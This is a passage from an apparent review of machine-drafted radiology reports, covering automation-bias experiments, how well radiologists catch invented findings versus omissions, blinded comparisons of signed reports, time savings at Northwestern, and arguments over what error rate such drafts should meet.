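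In a German experiment on brain scans, software's false alarms misled some radiologists. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on 20 scans. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five sample cases in which the software was right, to build their trust, and told them to look at its marks before the original images.

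The least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked vessels as certainly normal without the software, but only 23% with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Ratings by the most experienced readers didn't change. The software also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan secretly altered 30% of an AI system's ratings of 200 mammograms, moving each by one category, which made them wrong but still believable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when six radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36% of cases. Some of those decisions might have been wrong anyway, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

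Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in an older experiment. They gave 27 radiologists AI ratings for 40 mammograms, and 12 of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the software was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of the gap could come from differences between the mammograms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such reading experiments as early signals and not as firm estimates.

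The table compares the three experiments that grouped readers by experience. The middle figure for Pesapane's study follows from the published totals.

| Experiment | Result when the software was wrong | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammogram still rated correctly | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Wrong rating followed when shown first | 42% | 37% | 30% |
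| Kim and colleagues | Normal vessel still rated certainly normal (unaided rate in brackets) | 23% (63%) | 47% (60%) | 63% (63%) |

Experience helped in all three, but it fully protected readers only against the false aneurysms. The groups were also tiny, with three readers each in Kim's study and two in Pesapane's. Taib's readers had plenty of experience with mammograms and still missed cancers they had found unaided.

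In these experiments, the software was wrong in 30–50% of cases, far more often than a usable product would be. Frequent mistakes may make readers suspicious, so they might catch fewer errors from a better system. At Mayo, about one MAIRA-X report in 32 had a confirmed critical error, so a radiologist could easily sign 30 drafts in a row before seeing one with such an error. But the images in the experiments were often unusually difficult, and clear-cut mistakes in everyday drafts might be easier to catch. Pesapane's team regard their figures as evidence that the problem exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

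Radiologists don't seem to defer to machines more than to people. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from software rather than a colleague. The risk with drafts may come more from radiologists seeing an answer before they search the image than from special trust in AI.

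### Invented findings are easier to catch than omissions

A radiologist can check an invented nodule by looking at one spot, but has to search both lungs to check a sentence that calls them normal, even though the draft was meant to save that work.

Taib's results fit this explanation, since readers resisted the false marks but missed unmarked cancers. Kim's results show its limits, because pointing to the exact spot helps only if the reader can judge what is there. The false aneurysms were mostly arterial loops or funnel-shaped branch origins, which look like aneurysms to a beginner. Two of Kim's radiologists also said they would feel obliged to order follow-up for anything the software marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. An invented finding can therefore stay in a report even when the radiologist doesn't believe it.

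The radiologist can't identify invented comparisons or operations from the current image and has to check the earlier scan or the patient's notes.

A convincing explanation can also make a false finding harder to reject. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul gave ten readers 100 chest cases with a language model's suggested diagnosis and its reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that readers were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the reasoning was of higher quality (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a usually benign tumour for a cancer but described its appearance persuasively, and four of five readers agreed. Readers with more expertise had roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. Machine-written drafts are usually fluent and specific, so they may persuade clinicians in the same way.

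Many of Kim's readers assumed that the company had tuned its software to find nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. The same assumption is risky with drafted reports, because they can omit findings, as MAIRA-X's did.

The difference in detection also changes which errors patients are exposed to. Consider a hypothetical batch of drafts with 100 invented findings and 100 omissions. If radiologists catch 80% of the invented findings but only 40% of the omissions, the final reports will contain 20 invented findings and 60 omissions. A study that averaged the two rates would report 60% detection and hide the low detection of omissions, which is the more dangerous part of the problem.

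### Proofreading the text alone

Radiologists seem much better at catching errors when they only have to read text. Roman Gertz and colleagues in Cologne planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports and had six radiologists proofread the reports without the images. The errors included dropped or inserted words, misspellings and confusion between left and right. Senior radiologists found 89% of them on average, and the less senior radiologists and residents found 80%, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*.

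Detection rates were lower in other tests. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), 12 radiologists proofread Chinese emergency reports containing planted errors. Residents found 52–53% of the errors, while more senior radiologists found 69–94%. The paper also cites a study of head CT reports in which human readers caught 33–69% of factual errors.

People may miss errors in a report even when they have a correct version to compare it with. The radiologists who annotated CT reports for *RadMatch* had the correct report beside the altered one, but on average they logged only 70–84% as many errors as the researchers had planted. Some of the planted changes may have been too trivial to log.

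Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of errors in practice than the Cologne figures suggest. A proofreader can find many of the planted errors because the report contradicts itself, for example when the findings describe a fracture on the left and the impression puts it on the right. If a vision-language model misses a fracture, the findings and the impression will usually both omit it, so the text will be consistent. As *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* acknowledges, a text-only test can't show whether a report matches its image.

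The word "omission" also has a different meaning in these tests. In the Chinese study it meant missing words, or a finding that the report described but left out of its conclusion. Residents caught only 25–50% of the critical omissions even though the text contained a clue, which would be absent from a draft that never mentions a tumour.

Half of the reports in the Cologne test had an error, and proofreading was the readers' only task. A radiologist checking a draft also has to interpret the scan, and most drafts will have nothing seriously wrong. Access to the image helps with some mistakes, such as a finding that the text consistently places on the wrong side, but only if the radiologist compares the sentence with the image.

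### Readers who are not radiologists

Emergency doctors often act on an X-ray before a radiologist has reported it, so some hospitals may be tempted to show them the machine's draft directly. These doctors have information the software lacks, such as where the patient's pain is, but they have less practice than radiologists in finding a subtle abnormality that a draft left out. No experiment appears to have tested how many errors emergency doctors catch in complete drafts.

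The nearest evidence is a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians, most of them not imaging specialists, to work out why patients were short of breath. Their accuracy was about 73% without AI help. It fell to 61.7% when they had help from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be a reliable safeguard against flawed AI.

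In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists, emergency doctors and internal medicine doctors advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Telling an emergency doctor that a machine wrote the draft is therefore unlikely to be enough of a warning.

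### Which remedies work?

The remedy suggested earlier, reading the images before opening the draft, works only if radiologists then keep to their own reading. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who saw the altered rating only after making a decision still changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases. This was barely better than the 36.1% who followed the wrong rating when it came first.

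Pesapane and colleagues still recommend that radiologists first read the images unaided and record what they find, though their own result gives little support for this as a way to prevent rating errors. It may work better for findings that the draft omits. Radiologists can be persuaded to change a mammogram rating by one category because the rating is a matter of judgement. But a radiologist who has already written "nodule, left upper lobe" would have to delete a visible finding to agree with a draft that omits it. Nobody seems to have tested whether radiologists would do this.

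Showing where the software found its evidence had a larger effect in the same experiment. When the radiologists also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays of the image areas that most influenced the AI, they followed the altered ratings about half as often:

| When the altered rating appeared | Rating only | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After the radiologist's decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

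This probably overstates the benefit of the heatmaps. Every radiologist used them in the last session, after practice with the same mammograms. The heatmaps also presumably came from the unaltered model, so they could conflict with a falsified rating and reveal the mistake. When a model makes its own mistake, its heatmap may support the mistake. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations raised accuracy with the biased model only from 61.7% to 63.9%, which was not statistically significant.

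For a written draft, the equivalent would be to link each sentence to a region of the image. A radiologist could click on "small left effusion" and see the area the software based it on, which should make invented findings quicker to check. The links would help much less with omissions, because there is no region to show for a tumour the software never detected. Linking "lungs are clear" to both lungs adds no information and could give false reassurance.

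Developers have proposed other versions of this idea without testing them on readers. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends that software show whether each statement came from a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model, and flag unsupported claims. That would help with invented comparisons, which a radiologist can't recognise from the current image. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes software that cites similar past cases and produces no draft when confidence is low. Radiologists had not yet formally reviewed its output.

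Confidence scores could help radiologists decide where to concentrate. In Song's experiment, readers handled suggestions better when the model's confidence was higher, with an odds ratio of 3.82. But those suggestions may simply have been right more often, so this doesn't prove that displaying a score helps. A high score on a wrong suggestion can also do harm. To help with omissions, the software would need to show scores for findings it left out, for example "pneumothorax: 20% likely, not included". A long list of these would take time to read, and Taib's readers slowed from 25 to 34 seconds per case when the software showed four or more marks.

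Teaching doctors about AI's limitations does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had received such training were still misled by a language model's mistakes. The trial included only trained doctors, so it can't show whether training made them less likely to be misled. Practice on a particular model's typical mistakes might work better than general warnings, because radiologists would know which sentences to doubt.

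Software can also check the text after the radiologist has finished. In the Chinese study, a language model found 117 errors in 800 real emergency reports, and about 57% of its flags were correct. Such a checker could catch a wrong side or a dropped "no", but it has no access to the image. Catching omissions would take a program that also analyses the scan, like the one described earlier that flags areas a radiologist left unmarked. That program would help most if it tended to miss different things from the drafting model.

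## Are final reports more accurate when radiologists start from a machine draft?

On average, final reports that start from a machine draft seem at least as accurate as those written without one, and in one very large comparison they had clearly fewer serious discrepancies. Studies of the signed report test the radiologist and the draft together, so researchers don't need to count the errors in each draft. But the results are mostly averages, which can improve even while radiologists make new errors on scans where the draft is wrong. The time savings for most radiologists are also smaller than the headline figures.

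### Blinded reviews of signed reports

Between November 2023 and April 2024, some radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital group based in Chicago, wrote routine X-ray reports from machine drafts. The model that produced the drafts covered every part of the body and used the new images, one earlier examination and the reason for the scan. It was trained on about 4.2 million Northwestern examinations. Radiologists loaded the draft into their usual reporting software, edited it and confirmed that they had interpreted the images themselves.

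Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 reports that 22 radiologists wrote from these drafts with the same number from just before each radiologist first used a draft. They matched chest X-rays with chest X-rays. Differences in skill between radiologists therefore can't explain the results, but other changes over those months could.

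Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports, half from each period. They interpreted the images themselves before rating each report's accuracy from 1 to 4, and they didn't know which reports had started from drafts. Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, and reviewers found omissions about as often in both. Radiologists later corrected 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports with an addendum (a note added after signing) and 17 of the 11,980 that started from drafts.

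This result is reassuring about large effects, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Suppose 3% of reports written without drafts contain a critical error, as at the Mayo Clinic, and drafts raise that to 5%. A comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the increase. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 1,500 reports in each group. The addenda cover far more reports but include only errors that someone happened to discover.

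Radiologists could also choose whether to load a draft. If they mostly did so for simple X-rays, those reports should have been slightly more accurate anyway, which could hide a small harm from the drafts. The mix of body parts was similar in both periods, but the X-rays may not have been equally difficult.

Aidoc's results for its First Read drafting software are much more favourable. According to *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), independent subspecialists graded reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, using a scale adapted from RADPEER. They didn't know which radiologists had used First Read.

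| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-rays. All four discrepancy rates are far above the 0.2–0.8% that ordinary peer review usually finds, so these reviewers were probably stricter than colleagues usually are. They also rated about four in five of their disagreements as important, compared with about one in four in the Moscow programme. Either they ignored most minor differences or they counted fairly small ones as important.

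With so many cases, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger concern is that the scans read with First Read may have been simpler. Suppose the software had no effect, and radiologists made important errors on 8% of complicated CTs and 1% of simple ones. The published CT error rates would still appear if 49% of the scans read without First Read were complicated, compared with 20% of those read with it. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so case mix could more plausibly explain part of the gap than all of it. The gap could also reflect differences in skill if better radiologists were more likely to use the software. Aidoc, which makes First Read, released the figures as preliminary.

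### Does the radiologist improve on the draft?

A final report can be better than the radiologist's unaided work but worse than the unedited draft. In Khoobi and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment in Aachen, readers scored a kappa of 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with an empty template and 0.71 with a prefilled template. The software alone scored 0.81, so the readers gained about half of what they would have gained by accepting every suggestion. Most of their improvement came from reporting more of the findings that were present.

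This doesn't mean hospitals should stop radiologists from editing drafts. The template covered five types of finding, and the software had been trained to grade those five on images from the same hospital. A reader who noticed a pneumothorax or a broken rib had nowhere to record it and got no credit for it. Edits by a senior radiologist might also have helped more than edits by students and residents.

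In a Chinese study, junior radiologists clearly improved the machine drafts. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray model called Janus-Pro-CXR at three hospitals. Their paper, *From Bench to Bedside*, appears to be an early version of the DeepSeek study mentioned in the previous section. The researchers randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without the model's drafts, and one junior from each group reported on each of 297 patients.

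Five experienced radiologists gave reports written from drafts an average quality score of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for reports written without them. The scores also varied less with drafts (a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.81), which suggests fewer very poor reports. When the experts compared the model's unedited reports with those of juniors working alone, most of them preferred the model's report for only 30% of patients. That share rose to 53% when a junior had edited the draft.

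Because both groups reported on the same patients, one group can't have had easier cases. But with only three juniors in each group, one group could easily have been more skilled than the other. The statistical tests treated the reports as independent even though each group's reports came from three people, so the difference looks more certain than it is. The scores also appear to be for the juniors' reports before a senior radiologist corrected them, so the final reports may have differed much less.

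The two studies differ partly because of how good the software was compared with its users. Most substantial edits will improve the draft when the model is weaker than the radiologist, but more of them will be mistakes when the model is stronger on a particular finding. As models improve, radiologists will need to be more selective about which findings they overrule, but they will still need to look for findings the draft missed.

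### What an average can hide

The accuracy figures above combine scans that had sound drafts with scans that had faulty ones. This invented example applies First Read's overall rates to 1,000 CTs to show why that matters.

| | Scans | Important errors without drafts | Important errors with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is sound | 950 | 34 | 6 |
| Draft has an important error | 50 | 10 | 18 |
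| All | 1,000 | 44 | 24 |

Total errors fall by 45% when radiologists start from a machine draft. But when the draft is wrong, the share of final reports with an important error rises from 20% to 36%. At least eight of the patients whose reports had such an error would have had a correct report if the radiologist had worked alone.

Patients as a whole are still much better off with the drafts in this example, but the new errors would probably cluster in the diseases that the model is bad at recognising. This is a realistic concern because readers in the mammography experiments described earlier found fewer cancers when the software had missed them.

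Drafts may also have changed diagnoses in the Chinese study in ways that the quality scores don't capture. Juniors diagnosed pneumonia in 55% of patients when they used drafts and 36% when they didn't, a difference of about 56 of the 297 patients. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a phrase like "possible bilateral bronchitis" into a definite diagnosis. The experts may have preferred the firmer wording, but only CT scans or follow-up could show how many of the extra pneumonias were real.

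To separate the benefits from the new errors, researchers would have to grade both the draft and the final report, and have two radiologists read each scan, with one randomly assigned to see the draft. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't directly compare an edited draft with an independent report on the same X-ray, and they suggest double reading as a solution. Such a study would need roughly 120 faulty drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 36%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, that means about 2,400 scans, each read twice.

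### How much time do drafts save?

At Northwestern, the average time per report, counted from when the radiologist opened the X-ray, fell 15.5% with drafts, from 189 to 160 seconds. A control group that didn't use drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the drop.

However, the saving varied widely between radiologists. Huang and colleagues give each radiologist's times in their supplement. The table shows the five who used drafts most, with averages for the rest.

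| Radiologist | Reports written from drafts | Seconds per report before | Seconds with drafts | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,267 | 131 | 128 | 3 |
| 2 | 2,993 | 144 | 85 | 59 |
| 3 | 1,927 | 140 | 139 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,072 | 133 | 136 | −2 |
| 5 | 608 | 85 | 78 | 8 |
| The other 17 | 2,113 | 157 | 142 | 15 |

Radiologist 2 accounts for nearly 80% of the time saved. The other 21 radiologists saved an average of about 5 seconds per report, and seven of them were slower with drafts.

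The headline saving of 29 seconds is close to a simple average across the 22 radiologists. A simple average gives the same weight to a radiologist who wrote 29 reports and saved 192 seconds on each as to one who wrote 3,267 and saved 3 seconds on each. Averaged across reports, the saving was about 18 seconds, or 13%. Huang and colleagues found that the saving remained significant whichever radiologist they left out, presumably because their statistical model also gave a lot of weight to radiologists who wrote few reports.

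Radiologist 2 may have been slow at dictating and benefited from having the text ready, or may have checked the drafts less carefully than colleagues did. To find out, a department would need to compare the accuracy of that radiologist's reports before and after the change.

Drafts can slow radiologists down because each statement takes time to verify. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, describes a similar problem with software that flags findings, since radiologists have to track down every detection and work out whether it is real.

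In the Chinese study, the juniors took 119 seconds per report with drafts and 147 without, a saving of 18.5%. The saving was 21.5% for X-rays with three or more abnormalities, so it didn't come only from approving normal reports quickly.

The Aachen experiment found a much bigger saving, but about four-fifths of it came from the template rather than the AI. Readers took 88 seconds with free text, 37 with an empty template and 25 with a template prefilled by the AI. For the more experienced residents, prefilling saved only 5 seconds over the empty template, which was not statistically significant. The readers typed their reports, and radiologists who dictate might save less from a template. Still, a hospital that introduces templates and machine drafts together could easily credit the AI with time that the templates saved.

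### Less typing or less checking?

Starting from a machine draft might make reports less accurate if it saves time on looking at the image and not just on typing. In Aachen, novices were 20 seconds faster per X-ray with the prefilled template than with the empty one, partly because they looked at the image less. Their accuracy still improved because the software was good at grading the findings on the template. Looking less would be more dangerous for findings the software doesn't cover.

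Northwestern's radiologists clearly edited the drafts rather than just signing them. In a typical chest report, they made about three word changes for every ten words of the draft, and about six in other reports. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, so they don't show how many errors the radiologists caught. Each changed word was associated with about 1.2 more seconds of reporting time. At that rate, 25 changed words would use up the whole 29-second saving, which gives a hurried radiologist a reason to leave a doubtful sentence alone.

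Speed also matters to patients, because an accurate report can arrive too late to be useful. Aidoc cites a Neiman Health Policy Institute study in which the time American outpatients waited for a scan to be interpreted more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Even a modest time saving is therefore worthwhile if reports remain as accurate.

Much of the effect on accuracy depends on how a department uses the time that machine drafts save. At Northwestern, the time saved on about seven reports would be enough for a second radiologist to read one X-ray from scratch. If managers fill the time with more scans instead, some of the accuracy gain could disappear. In Ivanovic and colleagues' study of neuroradiologists, the error rate on the busiest shifts was more than twice that on the lightest.

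### Using a draft without showing it

A draft can also help catch errors even if the radiologist never reads it. Northwestern tested this with pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. For 80 days, software searched the model's drafts for new, clinically significant pneumothorax, excluding patients likely to have a known one, such as those recovering from chest surgery. The software logged its alerts without sending them to doctors, so they couldn't influence anyone's reading.

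The system screened 97,651 X-rays and raised 78 alerts, about one a day. Radiologists confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of the 78 in their final reports. They contacted the clinical team about an unexpected pneumothorax on 33 X-rays, and the system had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 73%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. The test used the radiologists' reports as its reference, so it couldn't count a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the system missed.

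Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. In a few cases, the faster alert could have mattered greatly. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's care team noticed the pneumothorax only after the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

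In the nine cases that the system failed to flag, the draft had reported no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists described eight of the nine pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. A radiologist who started from one of those drafts would have had to notice a faint abnormality that the text had already ruled out. Hiding the draft prevents it from influencing the radiologist's first reading, and an alert can still prompt a second look. However, the radiologist has to write the whole report, so hiding the draft saves no reporting time.

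## What error rate should be accepted?

A reasonable limit is that final reports that start as machine drafts should miss each dangerous finding no more often than radiologists' own reports on the same patients. This limit is easier to defend than a single percentage because measured error rates vary so much with the patients and the reviewers. Several competing standards exist, and many clinicians and patients say they would hold a machine to a stricter one than a person.

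### Matching radiologists

The simplest standard is parity, where a machine's reports contain no more serious errors than radiologists' reports on the same cases. Sharma and colleagues say the most important consideration in judging whether MAIRA-X is ready for use is how it performs relative to the original reports.

Unedited drafts often fall short of radiologists' reports. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology independently evaluated the company's previous model. Across 2,840 ratings, participants found 65.4% of the model's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

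Parity also depends on which radiologists the model is compared with. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model checked 638 reports for inconsistencies and flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's. Most flags were for mismatches between findings and impressions, so they measure careful writing more than diagnostic skill. Still, a model with a 15% flag rate would do worse than the first radiologist and better than the second.

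In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, the philosophers Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) suggest comparing software with the best human reasonably available to make the decision. A country's best chest radiologist can't read every X-ray, so at night in a small hospital the fair comparison may be a tired resident.

### How many errors must the radiologist catch?

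Parity matters most for the final report, since that is what clinicians act on. The residual error rate, the share of final reports that still contain a significant error, is

residual error rate = e(1 − d) + n

Here e is the share of drafts with a significant error, d is the detection rate, and n is the share of reports in which the reviewer adds a new error, for example by deleting a real finding. If h is the error rate of radiologists working without drafts, the final reports reach parity when

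d ≥ 1 − (h − n) / e

The Mayo Clinic's rates of critical errors were 4.6% for MAIRA-X's drafts and 3.0% for the original reports. At these rates, 46 of 1,000 drafts would have a critical error, and no more than 30 could still have one after review if they are to match the original reports. If reviewers add no errors, they have to catch 16 of the 46, or 35%. If they add errors to 10 other reports, they have to catch 26, or 57%, because only 20 of the original 46 can remain.

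The required detection rate is much higher with the rates that Mayo's senior radiologists confirmed on closer review:

| Rates used | Drafts | Radiologists | Must catch if n = 0 | If n = 0.5% | If n = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 4.6% | 3.0% | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| Confirmed errors only | 3.1% | 1.2% | 61% | 77% | 94% |

Nobody has measured d or n well for complete drafts. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, second readers found 38% of the cancers the first reading had missed, which would be just enough for the easiest case in the table. They also dismissed 4% of the cancers the first reading had marked correctly. If radiologists deleted important findings from drafts at the same rate, and 15% of X-rays had such a finding, n would be about 0.6%.

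The formula makes several assumptions. It takes 3.0% as the rate radiologists would achieve without drafts on the patients in question. It assumes that reviewers' corrections are right, and that the errors they add fall in reports that would otherwise have none. It also treats each faulty draft as having one error, which a reviewer either catches or doesn't. In fact, some of MAIRA-X's reports had several. They averaged 0.06 critical errors per report, compared with 0.03 for the originals, so reviewers would have to catch about half of all critical errors to match the radiologists' average. (Because those averages are rounded, the true requirement could be anywhere from 36% to 62%.)

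Omissions are probably harder to catch than incorrect statements. With a separate detection rate for each, the formula becomes

residual error rate = e₁(1 − d₁) + e₂(1 − d₂) + n

where e₁ and d₁ are for omissions and e₂ and d₂ are for incorrect statements. Sharma and colleagues don't give this split for critical errors, but omissions and incorrect sentences were about equally common in MAIRA-X's reports overall. Suppose each accounts for half of the 4.6%, and reviewers catch 80% of the incorrect statements.

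| Omissions caught | Residual error rate if n = 0 | If n = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 0% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

If reviewers add errors to 1% of reports, they have to catch at least a third of the omissions to stay within 3.0%. With the confirmed rates, they would have to catch 43% of the omissions even if they added no errors, and 75% if they added errors to 0.5% of reports.

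Missed findings probably make up more than half of the drafts' errors. When a reviewer changed "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax", the Mayo study counted an incorrect sentence rather than an omission. If 70% of the critical errors were missed findings and reviewers caught 40% of those, the residual rate with n at 1% would be 3.2%, just over the limit.

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness of any overall limit. Reviewers who caught no omissions could still meet it, at 2.8%, as long as they added no errors. The final reports would then reach overall parity with radiologists working alone, but 2.3% of them would have a critical omission. That is nearly twice the rate for radiologists working alone, which would be about 1.3% if their critical errors divide between the two types in the same way as their other errors.

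### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

One argument for a stricter standard is that a model repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that widespread use of AI can increase the risk of systemic errors with serious consequences. Individual patients also lose a safeguard, because a tumour that one radiologist overlooks may be caught by a different radiologist at the next scan, while the same model may well overlook it again.

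Repetition doesn't increase the total number of errors, though. If 3% of reports contain serious errors, a million reports will include 30,000 with serious errors, whether radiologists or a model wrote them. A developer can also correct a repeated fault at every hospital with one update, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of radiologists. Repetition is therefore a good reason to test a model on many kinds of patient before release and watch it closely afterwards, but a weaker reason to demand a lower overall error rate.

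The other argument is that invented findings can damage trust. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* points out that radiologists rarely report findings that don't exist, and more often miss subtle findings or misclassify ambiguous ones. A doctor who reads about an operation the patient never had may reasonably doubt the rest of the report.

People can also lose trust in software for poor reasons. After almost a year of preparation, a Copenhagen hospital introduced software that grades knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, and it misclassified the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how sceptical this made the team. But the software had an error rate of 13% in earlier testing, so it had about a one in eight chance of getting the first patient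 wrong. Radiologists and other readers had error rates of 10–14% on the same task.

A stricter standard would lead a hospital to reject software that is as accurate as its radiologists. The hospital would lose any time the software could save, and its reports would be no more accurate.

### What clinicians and patients say they would accept

After that first mistake, Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from humans and from AI in reports on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI. The software's error rate was about twice what they would accept from AI.

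The survey was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would change the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. These figures are for a low-risk diagnosis, so they don't show what the staff would accept for missed cancers.

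Larger surveys also find high expectations of AI. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reports 2019 responses from 632 eye, skin and imaging specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand. About 64% wanted AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. Among those in radiology and radiation oncology, 31% wanted decision-support software to outperform the best specialist. Only 5% of the members of the college for those two fields completed the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

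Oddly, the specialists expected more of software when a specialist would still make the diagnosis. They may have thought that a tool less accurate than its user would not help, but it could if it makes different mistakes from the user.

Patients can be stricter still. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where AI was already helping to read mammograms. The women were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of a machine that did, and most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. Two worried that a machine's errors would be systematic. All would accept AI as long as one radiologist was still involved in the first reading.

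This double standard almost disappeared when patients had to choose between complete services. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked 181 people, recruited through an eye-disease charity, to rank 13 ways of having a retinal scan read. The table shows how much each improvement raised a service's average preference score.

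| Improvement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| A human checks the result, instead of nobody | 2.55 |
| AI checks the result, instead of nobody | 2.39 |
| Error rate of 5% instead of 20% | 1.79 |
| Result in one day instead of four | 0.49 |
| Human first reader instead of AI | 0.02 |

Respondents cared a great deal about errors and hardly at all about who or what read the scan first. They also valued having a checker more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%, perhaps because they assumed a checker would catch most errors. More than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and some found the ranking too difficult, so these results may not hold for patients in general.

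These surveys are useful for learning what people worry about, but they are a poor basis for setting an acceptable error rate. Most people don't know how often radiologists are wrong, and a limit of 0% would rule out every radiologist and every machine.

### Counting serious errors more heavily

A standard could give serious errors more weight than trivial ones, and this can change which reports look worse. In the *RadMatch* test of altered CT reports, radiologists logged more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 compared with 741) but rated fewer of them clinically significant (198 compared with 262).

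Someone has to choose how much weight each type of error gets, and that choice can decide which model scores better. Suppose that on the same X-rays model A misses 10 serious findings and invents 40, while model B misses 5 and invents 120. If a miss counts ten times as much as an invented finding, A has the better (lower) error score, 140 to B's 170. If a miss counts twenty times as much, B has the better score, 220 to A's 240.

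Most of the Stockholm women would rather have an unnecessary follow-up than a missed cancer. Staff at a British hospital said something similar before they started using software to prioritise chest X-rays, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*. After using it, few of them found the number of false alarms acceptable. People who decide in advance how to weigh false alarms against missed findings may therefore change their minds within a month of real use.

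With a weighted score, many small improvements can also offset a missed perforated bowel. Setting separate limits for serious misses and false alarms avoids this, but it still requires reviewers to agree on which errors are serious, and they often disagree.

### Is a worse report better than a late one?

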